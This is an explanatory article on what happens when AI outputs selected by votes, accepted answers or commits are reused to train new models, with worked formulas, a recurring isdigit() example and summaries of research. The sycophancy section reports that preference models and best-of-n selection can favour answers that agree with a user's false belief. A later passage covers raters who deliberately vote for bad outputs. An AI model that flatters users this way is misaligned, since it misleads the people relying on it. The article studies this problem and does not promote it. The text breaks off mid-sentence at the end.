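# Feedback loops when AI outputs are selected by votes or acceptance and reused for training

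## How votes, accepted answers and committed code become training data

A large language model learns to produce text and code by training on large amounts of both. Developers prefer training material that carries some mark of approval, such as a forum post with many votes, an answer that the asker accepted, or code that a programmer merged into a project. People wrote nearly all of this material for most of the internet's history. Models now generate a growing share of it, and people vote on, accept and commit that output much as they do each other's work. A new model trained on this material therefore learns partly from the output of older models.

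A feedback loop forms when developers train models on selected model outputs. Model output is the text or code that a model writes, and it becomes synthetic data once someone trains on it. A selection signal is any mark, human or automatic, that a developer uses to decide which outputs to keep or weight more heavily.

### One answer, four steps

The loop begins when a model makes a suggestion. In an invented example, a programmer needs to check in Python whether a piece of text such as "42" is a number. She asks a chat model, and it suggests `isdigit()`, a built-in test that returns true when every character is a digit.

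In the second step, people select which suggestions to keep. The suggestion works on her data, which holds only positive whole numbers, so she keeps it. Later she posts it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in reply to someone else's question. The asker accepts it and seven readers vote it up. In the third step, the selected code is stored or published. The answer stays on the site, and her own code sits in a public repository. In the fourth step, a developer downloads both and trains a new model on them, which becomes slightly more likely to suggest `isdigit()` to the next person.

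The answer fails for "-5" and "3.14" because `isdigit()` returns false for both. Each person reasonably judged it by the case at hand, where it worked, so their acceptance shows only that they used the answer.

Researchers routinely download posts like these for training. For *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), they downloaded 60.5 million posts from Stack Overflow and a sister site through the Internet Archive. The Stack Overflow posts run from 2008 to 2025, so the last few years of them date from after the release of ChatGPT.

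### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training process adjusts the model according to how wrong the prediction was. GPT-2, an early model, received only this kind of training, on 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on a much smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate.

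A preference model is a separate model that reads an answer and gives it a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this penalty for each pair:

L = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

Here r_good and r_bad are the scores of the better and the worse answer. The penalty is about 0.69 when the scores are equal, about 0.13 when the better answer scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the penalty, which moves the scores toward the order given by the labels.

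In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from a preference model, a program that runs tests, or users. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the developers' term for everything after pretraining. Capability gains increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

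### Votes as a filter

Votes can determine which documents enter a model's training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted web pages of decent quality to train GPT-2, but filtering the web by hand was too expensive. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* describes how they instead collected the pages behind every outbound link posted on Reddit that had at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents, a dataset they named WebText. They treated 3 karma only as a hint that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

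Votes soon influenced the selection of pages that nobody had voted on. *The Pile* (2021), an open training corpus, includes web pages chosen by a classifier, a small program that sorts text into classes. The classifier was trained to tell ordinary web pages from those in OpenWebText2, a public dataset of upvoted Reddit links modelled on WebText. Pages that looked more like those in OpenWebText2 were more likely to be chosen.

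*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a later recipe, which ranks web pages with a classifier trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples were top-voted answers from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. An answer qualified if it had a score of at least 5 and its thread had at least three comments. If two answers tied, the researchers used the longer one. The other 100,000 good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset. A web page therefore ranks higher if it resembles what Reddit users voted for or what a model wrote.

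In one comparison of models with seven billion parameters, the filter raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from 25.5 to 38.3 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the votes, because half of the examples were synthetic. The researchers also tried another measure of popularity, ranking websites by how central they are in the web's network of links, but no fifth of the ranking did better than a random sample.

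Other researchers have reused the classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) applies it alongside a second one, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the original classifier's examples of good text are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, with little that reads like an encyclopedia or a book. The classifier measures how closely a text resembles those examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a classifier of this kind gave a 0 percent chance of being high-quality, and found that many were well written and informative.

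### Votes as labels

A vote can also tell a preference model which of two answers is better. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took the public archive of Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs, and scored every answer by a simple rule:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer; an answer with negative votes scores −1

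An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, because log2(8) is 3 and acceptance adds 1. An answer with 31 upvotes scores higher even if the asker did not accept it, because log2(32) is 5. Doubling an answer's upvotes raises its score by about 1, which is as much as acceptance adds. Because the logarithm is rounded, unaccepted answers with anything from 5 to 10 upvotes all score 3.

For each question, the researchers then drew two answers with different scores and marked the higher-scoring one as better. This gave 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. They built another 1.1 million from Reddit votes and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. Datasets of human judgements collected specifically for training usually contain thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The method appealed because a preference model trained first on the public pairs needed fewer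 of these expensive judgements.

The rule scores an answer only by its vote count and whether the asker accepted it, so it doesn't test whether the answer is correct. Suppose the `isdigit()` answer was accepted and has 7 upvotes, while a later reply has 3. The later reply tries to convert the text to a number and catches the error if that fails, so it also handles "-5". The rule scores the `isdigit()` answer 4 and the later reply 2. A preference model trained on this pair learns to rank the weaker `isdigit()` answer higher, and a language model trained against that preference model gets more reward for giving that answer.

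For a separate experiment in the same paper, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, threw away the original code, had models write new versions, and ran the tests on them. Here, by contrast, code counted as better if it passed. Such a test is an independent check because its rule stays the same when the model changes, though it can only catch mistakes that its author thought to test for.

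Labels from votes remain in use, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, applied the method to about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. But votes on human answers can be a poor guide to the quality of model output. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained a small preference model on upvotes alone and found that it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. On paired answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that used web search, its choices matched those of human judges 51.1 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The votes were probably only part of the problem, since adding five other kinds of training pair raised the same model's agreement only to 58.1 percent.

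### Live users and committed code

A company with its own product can collect feedback from its users instead of from a forum. Users press a thumbs-up button, choose between two answers or accept a line of suggested code, and the company turns those reactions into rewards. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described such a system that produces a new version of its model every five hours. A system like this could reward the model for the `isdigit()` suggestion as soon as the programmer accepts it, long before anyone types "-5". A slower signal is persistence, meaning whether the accepted code is still in the codebase some time later.

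Code can also become training data without any vote or click, if someone commits it to a public repository and a model developer later copies it. The data behind *daVinci-LLM* (2026), an openly documented model, includes about 187 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code collected from GitHub, the largest host of public code, using only repositories with at least 10 stars, which are users' bookmarks. It also includes about 220 billion tokens from an existing GitHub collection. The filters described for that collection cover licences, duplicates and the apparent quality of each file, but not stars. For much of that code, the only human approval may have been the commit itself, and programmers usually commit code to make a feature work, not to recommend it as a training example.

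The existing collection is labelled "non-synthetic" to distinguish it from 171 billion tokens of programming questions and answers deliberately generated with a model. The label describes where the files came from but doesn't identify who wrote them. A line that an assistant suggested and a programmer committed looks like any other line on GitHub. Unlabelled model output in a corpus that developers treat as human-written is called contamination.

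### Two loops

These routes belong to two loops that behave differently. In the product-log loop, a developer trains a model on its own users' reactions to that model. In the public-corpus loop, model output remains on a site or in a repository until a developer collects it for training. That developer may be a competitor of the one whose model wrote the output.

A company that trains on its own product logs controls the whole loop. It chooses which reactions to record and how to reward each one, and it can change the rewards if they favour bad answers. No one has that control over the public loop, because site owners set the posting rules, users vote, programmers choose which code to commit, and each AI developer filters the data in its own way.

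The public loop is also far slower. WebText contains no links from after December 2017, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 more than thirteen months later, on 14 February 2019. *daVinci-LLM* appeared in March 2026 with a mathematics collection whose web crawls end in 2024. During such delays, an error can gather votes, but readers also have time to notice it. The product-log loop can finish in hours, so both mistakes and their fixes can spread quickly.

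The most important difference between logged and published output is whether anyone can recognise it as the model's. A company's logs can record which version of the model wrote each answer, so the company can separate that answer from human text, give it less weight or test it again. Published output generally loses this record. A developer can try to preserve it with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) recounts that Google researchers watermarked machine translations because they feared training on their own output. Such a watermark helps whoever can detect it, but does little to identify the output of other companies' models.

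Taori and Hashimoto also model the public loop mathematically. In each round, people add m new examples of their own and k examples that the current model labelled or wrote, and the developer retrains on everything gathered so far. Let δ be the most that training can shift a measurable bias from its level in the training data. Under their assumptions, the total shift never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds pass. This limit is 2δ when human and model examples are equal in number, and 10δ when there are nine model examples for every human one. The result assumes that the human examples keep coming from an unchanging source, which makes them reference data. It also leaves out the second step of the loop, because the model's examples enter the pool without anyone voting on or rejecting them.

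A single line of code can enter both loops. When the programmer accepts `isdigit()` in her editor, the editor's maker may log a success, and once she commits the line to a public repository, any other developer can collect it.

### Three views of the outcome

One view is that selection improves the training data, because people and tests discard more bad output than good, so each new model learns from the better part of the previous model's output. A second view is that selection entrenches popular errors, because people approve wrong answers that look right, training makes those answers more common, and their familiarity then earns them more approval. A third view is that the outcome depends on the supply of fresh human data, and that without enough of it, repeated training on model output leads to model collapse regardless of the votes, with models losing rare content first and quality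 later.

The views differ on whether votes, acceptance and commits track correctness closely enough to remove more errors than they spread. They also differ on whether an independent check can catch the errors that people approve, how much of the public record already comes from models, and whether selection can make up for the loss of new human writing.

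## The view that selection makes reused output better

If user selection improves a model's training data, the gain could repeat each time users select from a new model's outputs in the same way. The image generator Midjourney, for example, responds to a request with four images, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains images that users picked this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modeled such a loop mathematically and proved that, in their model, repeated training on selected outputs optimizes human preferences.

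### Picking one output out of K

In each round, the current generator draws K outputs independently and a user picks one of them. The developer then trains the next generator on the picks. The user picks output x_i with probability

e^(r(x_i)) / [e^(r(x_1)) + e^(r(x_2)) + … + e^(r(x_K))]

The reward r(x) measures how strongly users favour output x. The developer sees which outputs users pick but not the rewards. Users pick an output about twice as often as a rival whose reward is 0.69 lower, because e^0.69 is about 2. Askell and colleagues used this rule with K = 2 in their preference-model penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a user picks the better answer.

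Let p_now(x) be the share of the current generator's outputs that are x, and assume that the next generator reproduces the shares among the picks exactly. Output x can turn up in any of the K places. The places are interchangeable, so the share of x among the picks is K times the chance that x turns up in one given place and wins:

p_next(x) = p_now(x) × average of K·e^(r(x)) / [e^(r(x)) + sum of e^r over the other K − 1 outputs]

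When K is large, the sum over the other outputs settles near K − 1 times the average of e^r. The term for x itself becomes negligible beside that sum, and K cancels:

p_next(x) = p_now(x) × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r over current outputs)

Selection therefore multiplies each output's share by e^r and divides it by the average e^r, so that the shares add up to 1. An output becomes more common if its e^r is above average and rarer if it is below.

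Suppose that a model answers the programmer's question with the correct conversion code 30 percent of the time and with `isdigit()` 70 percent of the time, and that e^r is twice as high for the correct answer. Each round then doubles the odds of a correct answer, which start at 3 to 7. After one round the odds are 6 to 7, so 46 percent of answers are correct. That share rises to about 63, 77, 87 and 93 percent over the next four rounds.

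Real users choose among fewer options, which slows the process. In the same example, the first round raises the share of correct answers from 30 to 41 percent if users see four outputs at a time, and to 37 percent if they see two. When users see K outputs at a time, one round can multiply an output's share by at most K, because an output cannot be chosen more often than it appears.

### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

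Repeating the large-K formula for t rounds multiplies each output's original share by e^(t·r(x)), again with rescaling. Almost the same expression appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a preference model. Developers look for a model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, p_0)

Here p_0 is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from p_0. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Let π* be the model that gives each output x a share proportional to p_0(x)·e^(r(x)/β). The objective then equals a constant minus β × KL(π, π*). This divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

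The two expressions match when β = 1/t, so five rounds of picking have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.2, without anyone training a preference model or running reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

In this idealised model of the public-corpus loop, developers who train on upvoted or committed model output are optimising for whatever made people vote or commit, even if they regard this as ordinary data collection.

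### What the theorems prove

Ferbach and colleagues prove that selection raises the average of e^r, and that the size of the gain depends on how much e^r varies between outputs. The large-K formula shows why. The new average is the old average of e^(2r) divided by the old average of e^r, which works out as

new average = old average + variance of e^r / old average

In the example, e^r can be set to 2 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. The average starts at 1.3 and the variance is 0.21, so one round adds 0.16. For any K the proof guarantees a gain of at least

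((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward that the starting model's outputs reach. With no variation there is nothing to select, and the gain is zero.

Because the average keeps rising but cannot exceed e^(r_max), the variance shrinks to zero over repeated rounds. The generator converges to the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could already produce, and even answers that users like only slightly less disappear. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative shares. For example, if two equally favoured answers start at 20 and 10 percent and everything else has a lower reward, they end at two thirds and one third.

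The researchers also ran the loop on a generator of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and a simulated user picked 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the class. The average reward rose again, but the numbers of images in each class became increasingly unequal.

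The theorems assume that users' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences that shift as users see more model output. When all training data comes from selected outputs, the modeled system can settle on any of several outcomes, and an option with an early advantage eventually takes over.

### Selection cannot supply a missing answer

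The formula multiplies shares, so a share of zero stays at zero. If a model never writes the correct conversion code, users can only choose among versions of `isdigit()`, and no number of rounds will produce the correct code.

The problem is nearly the same for a very rare answer. An answer that starts as one in a million outputs needs about 20 doublings to reach half of all outputs. But users can only pick it when they see it, and a user who sees four outputs at a time will see it about once in 250,000 requests.

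*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Recent measurements are mostly consistent with it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, all trained by rewarding correct final answers, with the models they started from. Yang counted the problems that a starting model got wrong in all eight attempts but the trained model could solve, then subtracted the reverse cases. This net gain added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more consistently.

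*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write formal specifications for programs. Given 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the trained model solved 33 that its starting model missed, and the starting model solved one that the trained model missed. The starting model may still have had a small chance of solving some of the 33, since an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each attempt will be missed in all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time. Real networks also generalise, so training on a success with one problem can change the answers to similar problems. The formula leaves this out because it treats each output's share separately.

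A checker can do more than select outputs if it also provides the right answer. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had a small model write short programs and predict four times what each would print. If any of the four predictions was wrong, Schröder added the program and its true output to the training data. Accuracy on 2,340 new programs rose from 8.3 to 16.7 percent over three rounds. The model could learn answers it had never produced because the interpreter supplied them.

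### How good a verifier must be

Besides relying on users' picks, developers can select outputs with a verifier, meaning any person, program or model that accepts or rejects each output. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked how reliable a verifier must be for training on the accepted outputs to work.

They study questions with two possible labels, where a model supplies the labels and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. Correct labels are in the majority among those kept if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

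p < p*, where p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a simple classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before selection (p) is below a limit (p*), and gets every answer wrong if p is above it. Without verification, correct and wrong labels are equally likely to be kept, and the limit is 50 percent. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones raises the limit to 75 percent, and a perfect verifier raises it to 100 percent.

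A verifier that keeps correct answers twice as often as wrong ones doubles the odds of a correct answer, as the users did in the `isdigit()` example. For that verifier p* is 67 percent, but the model in the example starts out wrong 70 percent of the time. By Feng and colleagues' formula, a classifier trained on the accepted answers would fail completely, whereas in Ferbach and colleagues' model the share of correct answers rises to 46 percent and keeps growing. The results differ because the classifier learns only the majority label for each kind of input, while the generator reproduces the mixture of correct and wrong answers. A language model is closer to the classifier if it always gives its most likely answer, and closer to the generator if it samples its answers.

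Rad and colleagues find that the requirement can be even weaker over many rounds of reinforcement learning, where a noisy checker only has to be more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In their analysis, the remaining errors slow learning but don't change the final result. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the checks while training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

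### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

Feng and colleagues tested their formula on a mathematical task. They trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, which are numbers that summarise what a matrix does. Its usual answer was within 1 percent of the truth in 20.2 percent of cases. When the model produced 50 candidates for each matrix, the best candidate was that accurate in 60.4 percent of cases. The candidate that the model itself ranked highest was that accurate in only 19.2 percent. Good answers were there to be selected, but the model's own ranking did not find them. (A later section covers models that check their own output.)

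The researchers then trained new models on these answers. Without verification, even 10 million examples produced a model worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried verifiers that kept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the original once p* passed about 0.65, meaning the verifier let through less than about 54 percent of wrong answers. The original model's usual answers were wrong about 80 percent of the time, so the verifier could be somewhat worse than the formula suggests.

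Their other experiment used news summarisation, a task with no single correct answer. The researchers trained Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on every human summary in the dataset.

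This is a striking result for selection, but although the selected texts were model output, the researchers needed a human summary of every article to choose them. How well a model writes answers is also a poor guide to how well it selects them. The newer Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when the researchers let it choose, the result was about the same as choosing at random. Llama-2's own choices worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, and its selection also covered articles that it had not seen in training.

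### Early gains and the verifier's knowledge

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the loop over many rounds. Its mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors affects an outcome. The verifier has its own estimate, called its knowledge center, and accepts a synthetic data point if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. The developer sees only whether each point was accepted, not the verifier's estimate.

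The early gains come from removing chance errors. A model fitted to a small sample picks up accidents of that sample and reproduces them in its output. The verifier rejects many of the resulting points, so the next model depends less on those accidents. But the verifier's own errors pull the model away from the truth, so one round helps if it removes more error than the verifier adds.

Repeated rounds move the model towards the verifier's estimate. Yi and colleagues measure the gap between the two as an average squared distance and prove that

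gap after k rounds ≤ ρ^(2k) × starting gap + noise

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples per round keeps growing. With ρ = 0.8, the first term falls to about 1 percent of the starting gap after ten rounds. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. If the verifier is slightly wrong, accuracy can improve for several rounds and then level off or decline.

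This is consistent with the rule that selection cannot create a missing answer, because the regression model adds random noise to its outputs, so every value has some chance of appearing. Selection shifts the centre of the outputs, and rare values become common in the next round.

Yi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images and a verifier on up to 60,000. In each round, they kept the 10 percent of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best generator had an FID of 21.17 (FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better). A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Retraining without the verifier made the images much worse, and with verifiers trained on fewer real images, image quality stopped improving early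 or declined.

The strongest verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the initial generator. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from information in real data that reached the generator through the verifier's choices. This explains the benefit of selection more clearly than the idea that a model improves by training on its own output. Each decision to accept or reject an output gives the next model a little information from the selector, until the model has learned what the selector's decisions can teach it.

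This is less certain to hold for language. Yi and colleagues note that their theory assumes a single true answer for the model to approach, which may not exist for ordinary text. They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, using human summaries to select which outputs to keep. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain.

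### Rejection sampling

The usual form of selection by verification is rejection sampling. A developer has a model attempt many tasks whose answers a program can check, discards the failures and trains on the rest. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers collected a strong model's attempts at programming tasks and kept only those that passed all their unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. They then trained a smaller model on the 40,820 attempts that remained.

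*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a comparison of two copies of a model, each trained on 1,181 of that model's own task records. The copy trained on filtered records averaged 0.421 across several tests, about twice the 0.205 averaged by the copy trained on unfiltered records.

Developers can also repeat the process. For *Goedel-Prover* (2025), a model wrote 16 candidate proofs for each mathematical statement, and the proof-checking language Lean tested them. The researchers kept one valid proof per statement, trained a new prover on these proofs, and used it to try to prove the statements again. *OptProver* (2026), which used a similar loop, reports the largest improvement in the first round and smaller ones afterwards, as the remaining problems became harder.

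Gains can last longer when the program checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a small model for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems. Without a filter, the model's accuracy fell from its initial 80.5 percent to 73.2 percent. Keeping only solutions with the right final answer raised accuracy to 86.6 percent by the third round, but it slipped to 85.8 percent by the fifth. Zhang then added checks on the arithmetic and consistency of the working, which rejected about a third of the solutions with right answers, and accuracy rose in every round to reach 91.0 percent. A right answer can come from faulty reasoning, and a model trained on such solutions learns the faulty reasoning too.

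### The assumption behind the case

All of these results depend on the selector favouring correct outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop increases reward, but their theorems do not cover correctness. In the `isdigit()` example, the correct answer reached 93 percent only because it had the higher reward. If users preferred `isdigit()`, the error would become more common under the same formula, which is where the opposing view starts.

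The assumption that selection improves reused output is easy to defend for mathematical proofs, because Lean rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. Unit tests support it less firmly. A test of number recognition that uses only positive whole numbers would also pass code that relies on `isdigit()`, which rejects negative numbers and decimals. The case for selecting by votes, accepted answers or commits still needs evidence that these signals rank correct answers above wrong ones.

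## The view that selection entrenches popular errors

In the earlier example, the correct answer came to dominate because users preferred it. The same reweighting spreads a wrong answer that users prefer. Suppose a model gives the correct conversion code 90 percent of the time and `isdigit()` 10 percent of the time, but programmers slightly favour `isdigit()` because it is shorter and works on the data they have. Let e^r be 1 for the correct answer and 1.5 for `isdigit()`, so a programmer who sees one of each picks `isdigit()` 60 percent of the time.

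The odds of a correct answer start at 9 to 1. Each round of selection and retraining multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, so after n rounds

share of correct answers = 9 / (9 + 1.5^n)

The share of correct answers is 86 percent after one round, about 54 percent after five and 13.5 percent after ten. The average of e^r rises from 1.05 to 1.43, so a developer who tracked only user approval would think the model was improving. If users see only two outputs at a time, the share of correct answers falls more slowly, to 78 percent after five rounds and 57 percent after ten.

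Ten rounds could take a decade or more in the public-corpus loop. They would take about two days in Cursor's product-log loop at the five-hour interval the company described, although each of those updates probably changes a model much less than a full round of the formula does.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for an unwanted trait to spread. For one round of selection with large K, it amounts to

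change in the share of wrong answers = p(1 − p) × (W − C) / (average of e^r)

Here p is the current share of wrong answers, and W and C are the averages of e^r among wrong and correct answers. The share of wrong answers grows if and only if W is greater than C. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a rare error spreads slowly at first. With the numbers above, an error that makes up 1 percent of answers rises by half a percentage point in a round, while one that makes up 50 percent rises by ten points.

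A few very appealing errors can be enough to make W, the average of e^r over wrong answers, larger than C, the average over correct ones, because e^r grows steeply with r. Suppose every correct answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of wrong answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3. The average reward for wrong answers is only 0.3, yet W is about 2.9 and C about 2.7. Users who reject most errors can still make errors more common by picking the most convincing ones.

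### Why a small bias does more harm than noise

Random clicking slows selection but does not reverse it. Suppose that half of all users click at random. Their clicks fall on each output in proportion to how often it appears, so only the other half's choices change the shares. In the example where users favoured the correct answer two to one, the correct answer's share would rise from 30 to 38 percent in the first round, instead of to 46 percent.

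Random errors also average out. With 10,000 independent votes, chance typically moves an even split by about half a percentage point, and with more votes it moves it less. A 60–40 preference for the wrong answer is just as strong after a million votes. (Votes are not always independent, since early votes can attract later ones.)

The difference grows over repeated rounds. If each round randomly multiplied or divided the odds by 1.5, ten rounds would typically change them by a factor of about 3.6 in one direction or the other. Ten rounds of bias in the same direction would change them by a factor of 58. A weaker bias mostly takes longer to have the same effect. If e^r were only 5 percent higher for the wrong answer, the share of correct answers would still fall to half after about 45 rounds.

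When a loop trains only on selected output, a slight change in people's preferences can completely change the final result. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) find that this instability occurs when models retrain on synthetic data alone and that mixing in reference data removes it.

### Evidence of a bias toward agreement

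Shapira and colleagues looked for such a bias in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and either added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer or had the user challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

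They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the others. The results on most prompts thus support the view that selection improves output, while the rest support the view that it entrenches popular errors. The experiment selected answers once and did not retrain a model over many rounds, so it confirms the direction of the effect but not how large it would become.

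Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason people might reward errors. A person who asks a question often holds the misconception behind it, and will tend to favour an answer that confirms it. They conjecture that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophancy than ratings from someone else, but they do not test this. If they are right, the problem would affect accepted answers on Stack Overflow and thumbs-up clicks in chat products, where the person who asked is also the judge.

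### Preferences that follow the model

Users' preferences may also change in response to what models show them. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted their opinions on the topic. In their own mathematical model, each output has features, such as tone or subject, and users give each feature a weight. The reward measures how well an output's features match those weights. After each round of retraining, the weights move toward what the new model produces:

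new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the model's output

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly users adapt. Suppose users are at first indifferent between two answers, and the model gives one of them 60 percent of the time. Users come to like that answer slightly more and pick it more often, so the next model gives it even more often. If it had started at 40 percent, the other answer would have won. Neither step depends on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer can win if it starts ahead.

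Wei and colleagues call this takeover by an early leader "winner lock-in". They prove it only for a fairly narrow case, in which the model trains on user-selected output alone, the leading output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces, and users' preferences are already close to that output's features.

In the main experiment, simulated users selected images from a generator for 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the images to more than 95 percent. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. This is good evidence that starting preferences matter. The evidence about changing preferences is weak because the researchers set β to 0.01, so the starting preferences still had about 82 percent of the weight after 20 rounds. Fixed preferences would probably have given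 much the same result.

With enough reference data, the outcome no longer depends on the starting point. When real images from all ten classes made up 90 percent of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal in number whichever class users preferred at first. Even if users pick at random, the theorem behind this result guarantees a single outcome only when reference data makes up more than five sixths of the training set. With preferences as strong as those in the experiment, the guarantee would hold only if selected model output made up less than one part in ten billion of the training set.

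Wei and colleagues describe these limits as worst-case, and smaller amounts of real data helped in practice. In a run where half of each training set was real images, each of four classes that users did not favour still accounted for about 6 to 8 percent of the output after 20 rounds.

### Models that train on each other's output

In the public-corpus loop, a model also learns from its competitors' output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data and both unselected and user-selected model output, some of it from the other model. The paper measures a model's alignment as its average reward on a fixed set of test inputs. More user selection improves this measure when a single model trains on its own output, but with two models, more selection for one can lower its own long-run alignment or the other's.

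In an invented example with the same kind of mathematics, user selection makes model A's answers one point more accurate but also one point shorter. Model B trains on those answers, has fewer explanations to learn from, and becomes two points less accurate. Model A then trains on B's answers and also loses two points. It ends up one point less accurate than it would have been without the extra selection, even though every user picked the more accurate answer.

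Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example in which a text model and an image model learn from each other. More selection lowers the text model's reward at the point where both models would stop changing. But with the numbers they chose, repeated retraining moves the models away from that point, so the example does not show what would happen in a working loop.

Their experiment with image generators is better evidence. Simulated users of the first generator preferred warm colours, and users of the second preferred cool ones. Each generator trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half user-selected. The researchers then gave the first generator 2,000 more selected images per round. Its reward rose when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the other generator, but fell in a setting where that share was larger. The extra images tended to lower the second generator's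 reward in settings where it took all of its synthetic data from the first.

The researchers call their experiments "stress tests and existence proofs". The colour preferences in them were direct opposites, whereas most programmers want working code whichever assistant they use, so the conflict between coding models is probably smaller. A test on text found no comparable harm. One small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on the other's output, and its reward on its own task barely changed. That may be because the tasks were too different for changes in one to affect the other.

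### Careless and malicious votes

Some people may also vote for bad outputs on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a group of such raters to the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied. Let q be the group's share of all raters, and let s be the reward that guides its choices. When K is large, their update rule means that one round changes the average of e^r by

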